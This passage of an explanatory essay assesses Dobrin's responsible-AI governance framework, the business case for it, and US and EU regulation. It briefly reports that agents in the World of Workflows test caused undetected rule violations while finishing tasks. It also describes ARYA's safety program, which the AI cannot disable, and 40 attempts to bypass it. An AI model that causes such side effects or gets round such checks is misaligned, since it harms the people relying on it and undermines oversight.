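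*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) defines an outsider more loosely, as anyone who isn't on the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. An internal auditor might qualify, and using one would cost less than certification but be less independent. The researchers tried their framework on a company's document-tagging tool and a government agency's tool for allocating housing resources. These two tests show that people can use the framework, but not that it prevents harm.

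### Models and agents from a supplier

The upper levels of the maturity model depend on a company having access to its models' history. Suppose the retailer replaces its hiring model with an agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. The agent reads applications, ranks them and emails candidates, and it runs on a supplier's general-purpose model. The retailer can't list everything that model learned from, so it leaves that part of the FactSheet blank or copies what the supplier chose to disclose. When the supplier updates the model, the ratio may change for reasons nobody at the retailer can trace.

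RAI UK's *Frameworks and Toolkits* (2025) says that responsible AI frameworks tend to neglect continuous monitoring after deployment and the assurance of bought services, and warns that "checkbox compliance" creates a false sense of security. Dobrin's approach does better than that on monitoring. For bought systems, the Responsible AI Institute's *Accelerating Your Responsible AI Journey* offers supplier checklists, documentation requirements and recommended contract language. The retailer might use a contract to demand notice of every update and time to test it. That would help, but the retailer would still rely on the supplier's word for much of what level 4 is supposed to capture automatically.

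The retailer can still calculate the selection ratio, because that requires only the applicants and their results. It can also log the model's version, the instructions it gave the agent and everything the agent sent. A company that buys its models should rely more on the outcome checks of level 2, because the lineage it can build at level 3 will have a large gap.

An agent's actions are harder to monitor than its rankings. Dobrin's 2026 paper *ARYA* discusses World of Workflows, a test from January of that year that set 234 tasks in a realistic business system with more than 4,000 rules. Leading language models of the time could complete a task while causing failures or rule violations elsewhere in the system that they didn't detect. The retailer's agent might close a vacancy correctly and, in doing so, cancel interviews that another branch had arranged. The selection ratio wouldn't show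 this, so the retailer would have to monitor the connected systems as well.

### Safety as an "architectural constraint"

In *ARYA*, Dobrin and Chmiel describe safety as an "architectural constraint" that governs every operation, rather than a policy layer added afterwards. In their design, a separate safety program must approve any action that would change something, and the AI can't switch off or rewrite that program, even while improving its own code. The system also records the data, model versions and intermediate steps behind each output.

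Much of this extends Dobrin's earlier view. The records are a more detailed form of lineage, and the safety program takes level 5 further by checking individual actions as well as whole models. IBM's ethics review relied on people as the final barrier, and they could weigh a case and approve it with conditions. The newer design instead relies on limits that no part of the system can override, though human operators still have to approve safety-critical operations.

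People also have to choose the limits, which is easier in some fields than in others. Many of the paper's examples come from physics, such as the energy balance in a chemical reactor, and no comparable equation exists for fair hiring. The paper presents the design as a way to keep humans in control, not as a statement about social or ethical alignment. The design could stop the retailer's agent from sending rejections without permission, but the retailer would still have to decide whether 0.80 is the right limit.

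The evidence comes largely from ARYA Labs' tests of its own product. The safety program blocked all 40 attempts to bypass it, which is encouraging, but 40 is a small number of attempts to support the claim that nothing can bypass it. ARYA Labs also treats World of Workflows as support for its design. Its system achieved a perfect match on 30.5% of that test, only slightly above the best published language model result of 28.1%.

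*ARYA* also reports that the system solved none of the problems in a standard software engineering test, and acknowledges that it doesn't replace language-model agents for such open-ended work. A retailer that wants a general-purpose agent will probably still have to buy one from another supplier. It could still apply the paper's central idea by putting a permission check between the agent and the retailer's applicant records. It wouldn't need to know anything about the supplier's training data to do this.

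## Is responsible AI good business, as Dobrin argues?

The reviews, records and monitoring in Dobrin's framework cost money, and he usually justifies the expense by arguing that a company earns it back. His argument consists of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

Dobrin told Hyperight in 2022 that society won't accept AI it can't trust. If a retailer's recruiters think a hiring model is unfair, they will ignore its scores, and the retailer will have paid for software that nobody uses. Customers who distrust a company's AI may also go elsewhere.

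The second claim is that ungoverned models expose a company to fines, damage to its reputation and accusations of bias. In the same interview, Dobrin listed these as dangers of level 0, the lowest level of IBM's maturity model. Governance should make expensive failures less likely and limit the damage by catching them early.

Dobrin's third claim is that good governance speeds up work. He told Emerj that governance done well turns "from being a roadblock into being an enabler". Suppose a lender's team spends nine months building a model, only for the lawyers to reject it because of the data it uses. If the lender had settled its rules in advance, the team would have known in the first week that it couldn't use that data.

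### The figures Dobrin used

Dobrin supported the business case in December 2020 with the documentation survey that IBM had commissioned from the polling firm Morning Consult. Its 68% figure for time spent on documentation suggests a burden, but not that FactSheets would lighten it. The survey also found that 84% of AI professionals agreed that consumers are more likely to choose a company that is open about its AI and has an ethical framework for it. This figure reflects the professionals' guesses about what consumers would do.

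In 2022, Dobrin told Hyperight that 79% of chief executives were prepared to implement AI ethics practices, while less than a quarter of organisations had acted. Both figures come from the IBM Institute for Business Value's *AI ethics in action*, published that March and based on a 2021 survey by IBM and Oxford Economics of 1,200 executives in 22 countries. In 2018, 20% of chief executives had said they were prepared to act. The share of organisations that had put an ethical principle into practice ranged from 13% to 26%, depending on the principle.

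These are opinions and intentions. Showing a return would require comparing what companies earned or lost with and without governance. Dobrin treats the gap between intention and action as an opportunity for companies that move first, but if governance paid off quickly and visibly, more of those willing chief executives would presumably have adopted it already.

The gap hasn't closed since. The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), which covers almost 3,000 companies, reports that many are experimenting with AI faster than they are formalising accountability and oversight. This doesn't prove that governance is unprofitable, since limited training and uneven organisational support could hold back even a profitable practice. Deng's (2026) review of five years of research, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, lists both among the barriers.

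IBM's 2022 report also contains some evidence against a simple version of the trust claim. In a separate survey of 14,526 adults, 43% gave social media platforms an A or B for responsible use of technology such as AI, compared with 41% for banks and 34% for retailers. None of these industries got a good grade from a majority, yet people kept using all of them. Distrust probably matters more when people can easily refuse the AI or switch to a competitor.

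### What IBM and Dobrin were selling

IBM had products to sell when Dobrin cited these figures. Besides FactSheets, his 2020 post announced a new consulting service. He also recommended IBM's governance software and AI strategy practice to Hyperight. Emerj (2022) disclosed that IBM sponsored the January 2022 podcast episode in which he made the case for speed. The Responsible AI Institute later promoted its own assessments and had corporate members, including Amazon Web Services and Boston Consulting Group. His later companies have also sold products or advice related to the problems he describes.

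People often sell what they believe in, and IBM gave away its Fairness 360 bias-testing tools, which Dobrin said many of its biggest competitors used. But commercial interest affects which evidence the public sees. A company that sells governance has good reason to commission surveys about the need for it, and little reason to publish one showing that customers saw no return.

### Profits and share prices

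IBM has since tried to measure the return directly. *The AI ethics trust engine*, which the IBM Institute for Business Value published with the University of Notre Dame in October 2025, uses an Oxford Economics survey of 915 executives in 18 industries. It divides companies into four groups by the share of their AI spending that went to AI ethics. The top group, which spent 10% or more, credited AI with 34% more operating profit in 2023 than the bottom group, which spent 5% or less.

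The 34% is a relative difference. IBM's chart shows the change in operating profit that executives attributed to AI, on a scale that stops at 9%, so the gap might be between rises of 6% and 8%. The profit figures are also the executives' own estimates.

It isn't clear that the spending caused the profit either. A company that already does well from AI can afford more ethics staff, and 60% of the executives called a lack of money a key obstacle. IBM acknowledges that ethics spending explains only a modest part of AI's benefit and that the link most likely reflects how mature a company's use of AI is. The accounting and consulting firm EY also found that companies with real-time monitoring and oversight committees reported fewer risks and stronger returns. Its survey doesn't establish cause either, and EY sells advice on the subject.

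The best independent evidence comes from the stock market. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) studied how US shares moved after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, which drew investors' attention to AI's risks as well as its promise. They excluded technology firms and sorted the rest by their existing ESG scores, which rating agencies use to judge how companies manage environmental, social and governance risks. Over about two weeks, shares in the lowest-scoring fifth returned 2.9 percentage points less than expected, and those in the highest-scoring fifth about 1 point more. The gap was larger among firms more exposed to AI, and scores for privacy and data security mattered most.

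Their model suggests which companies have most to gain from better management. In it, the extra chance of an AI disaster is proportional to

$$z(1-s)^2$$

where *z* is how heavily a firm uses AI and *s* is the quality of its risk management, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising *s* from 0 to 0.5 removes three quarters of the extra risk, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 removes only the last quarter. The share prices fit this pattern. The lowest-scoring fifth did 2.3 points worse than the middle fifth, but the differences among the higher groups were small. Investors therefore gave companies a reason to avoid being among the worst, and much less reason to be among the best.

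Two further results complicate Dobrin's case. Analysts didn't revise their profit forecasts differently for low-scoring and high-scoring firms, so investors seem to have wanted compensation for extra risk rather than expecting lower earnings. And during 2023 and 2024, a portfolio that bought low-scoring firms with high AI exposure and bet against their high-scoring counterparts gained around 55%. A weakly managed company may still find it more expensive to raise money, because investors demand higher returns, but those who bought its shares after the initial fall did very well.

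ESG scores are also only a rough measure of AI governance. A score from October 2022 reflects how a firm handled general matters such as data security, and a firm with a good score might never have checked its hiring model for bias.

### The cost of incidents

Some AI failures have been expensive. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) examined five US firms and found that their shares lost an average of 21% in the short term, beyond what market movements would predict. With only five firms, one disaster could account for much of that average.

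*RealHarm* (2025), a wider review of publicly reported failures of chatbots and similar systems, suggests that severe consequences are less common. Almost 90% of the incidents damaged the reputation of the organisation that used the system, but only about a fifth of those had severe consequences, such as heavy international press coverage or the loss of the system. Slightly over 10% of all incidents created legal liability. Failures that never reached the press probably harmed the organisations less, so the typical damage may be smaller than these cases suggest.

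It is harder to establish whether governance prevents incidents. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, analysed 480 cases from a public database of AI failures. Companies' own monitoring had detected only 24 of them, and 87.5% of those showed at least partial compliance with the EU AI Act's monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3% of the cases outsiders detected.

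The comparison behind this apparently huge advantage for companies that monitor their models is partly circular, because the researchers counted the way an incident came to light as one sign of monitoring. They also warn that companies with internal monitoring may be better governed in other ways. Every case in the sample is a failure, so the study can't show how many failures good governance prevented.

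### Speed and expense

None of these studies compares how long similar projects took with and without governance, so the evidence for Dobrin's third claim is mostly testimony. Manav Misra, chief data and analytics officer of Regions Bank, told IBM that involving oversight staff early brings faster feedback and speeds up development. This is plausible for a bank, where risk managers and regulators will ask questions anyway and answering them early saves rework, but a company that faces no such questions has less delay to avoid.

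Governance also uses money that companies could spend on other work. In IBM's 2025 survey, AI ethics accounted for 7% of companies' AI spending in 2024. *Why AI Governance Is a Business Imperative for Scaling Enterprise Artificial Intelligence* (Jyoti, 2023), a white paper sponsored by IBM, describes two customers that spent about 15% and 25% of their AI budgets on governance tools. Both thought the money was well spent, but a sponsored paper is unlikely to include dissatisfied customers.

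Jyoti also reports that organisations ranked the lack of governance and risk tools as the second-biggest barrier to adopting AI, after cost. The ranking means little, because between 50.8% and 54.3% of respondents chose each of the ten barriers listed.

Too much caution also has drawbacks. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *From Oversight to Advantage*, Pippa Begg, chief executive of the advisory firm Board Intelligence, says that boards often concentrate on AI's risks because it feels safer, and that this can create "paralysis". In IBM's 2025 survey, 62% of executives reported regular tension between business goals and ethical values, which suggests that good governance doesn't always help the business.

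### Harm that costs the company little

All three of Dobrin's claims depend on the harm from a company's AI also hurting the company. When it doesn't, the business case gives the company no reason to prevent that harm.

Suppose a retailer can correct a biased hiring model for $500,000. It estimates a 2% chance that anyone will prove the bias, and losing the case would cost $10 million. The expected cost of doing nothing is therefore $200,000, so on purely commercial grounds the retailer should leave the model alone. This calculation leaves out the rejected applicants, who bear most of the harm. The figures are invented, but the low chance of proof is realistic because each applicant sees only her own result.

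*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examines how often companies treat such harm as a risk to themselves. US-listed companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings the companies involved made before and after each one. In half the cases, the company never disclosed that type of risk.

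Filings covered the relevant risk in 67% of cases where a system malfunctioned, made errors or had a security weakness, but in only 2% of cases of broad social harm, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, mentioned no matching risk in the annual report it filed before the changes or the one it filed after.

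A harm that a company didn't disclose may still have cost it money. The company may have failed to report the cost, or the cost may have been too small to matter to a business of that size. Still, we would expect this pattern if companies attend mainly to harm that someone can make them pay for.

The range of harms that filings cover can change, which helps Dobrin's argument. Before 2024, filings missed 85% of the incidents in which discrimination or toxic content demeaned a social group. Since then, they have missed only 3%. The change followed ChatGPT's release and coincided with new European rules, and the researchers can't separate the two causes. But filings still missed 96% of the broad social harms in the later period.

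Dobrin doesn't seem to justify responsible AI by profit alone. In Austin, he described a $10 million facial recognition project that conflicted with IBM's policies, which protected people in a crowd who weren't its customers. IBM may have protected its reputation too, but in his account the decision rested on the policy and required no forecast of returns. A governing body that can stop a profitable project is useful because the business case sometimes supports the wrong decision.

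### Regulation

Setting up such a body is voluntary, so Dobrin's support for regulation is a better answer to the objection about harm to outsiders, though he didn't present it as one. He told AI Business in late 2022 that regulation "is going to be required". If a regulator raised the penalty for the retailer's biased model from $10 million to $40 million, the expected cost of doing nothing would rise from $200,000 to $800,000, and correcting the model would become cheaper. Inspections that raised the chance of proof from 2% to 8% would have the same effect.

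Legal pressure seems to change what companies do. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition system eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for practices it prohibits.

While at IBM, Dobrin supported the company's proposal for "precision regulation", which would set different rules for different uses, require transparency, and have government and industry regulate together. He told Hyperight that governments should concentrate on the types of AI with the most potential for harm and avoid a "blanket ban". This approach suits lending and hiring, where a regulator can identify the use and the people at risk, better than it suits diffuse harm. A change to a search engine, for example, may look harmless in any single search.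 Joint regulation also gives companies a say in writing the rules, and the people those companies harm need a say too.

Regulation would also solve a free-rider problem that Dobrin's reasoning raises. He told Emerj that all companies are better off when fewer of them "get in trouble". But if good conduct protects the whole industry's reputation, each company can benefit while leaving the expense to others. The study of financial firms found that an incident at one firm reduced share prices across the industry by only 0.13% over three days, so competitors have little financial reason to police one another.

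After leaving IBM, Dobrin wrote about regulation again in posts listed under Silicon Sands News' *AI Safety*. In September 2024 he held AI developers and deployers responsible for product safety, and in February 2025 he argued for a "streamlined national framework" in the United States. Such a framework could include the public regulator he had called for in 2023, or it could be a light federal law that overrides stricter state ones.

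The Trump administration has since proposed something closer to the second. In its March 2026 framework, it proposes overriding state AI laws and asks Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). Mollenkamp reports in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that a bipartisan draft bill would override state laws on AI development for three years. If a federal law removed a state's penalties for biased hiring software without replacing them, it could again be cheaper for the retailer to leave its model uncorrected.
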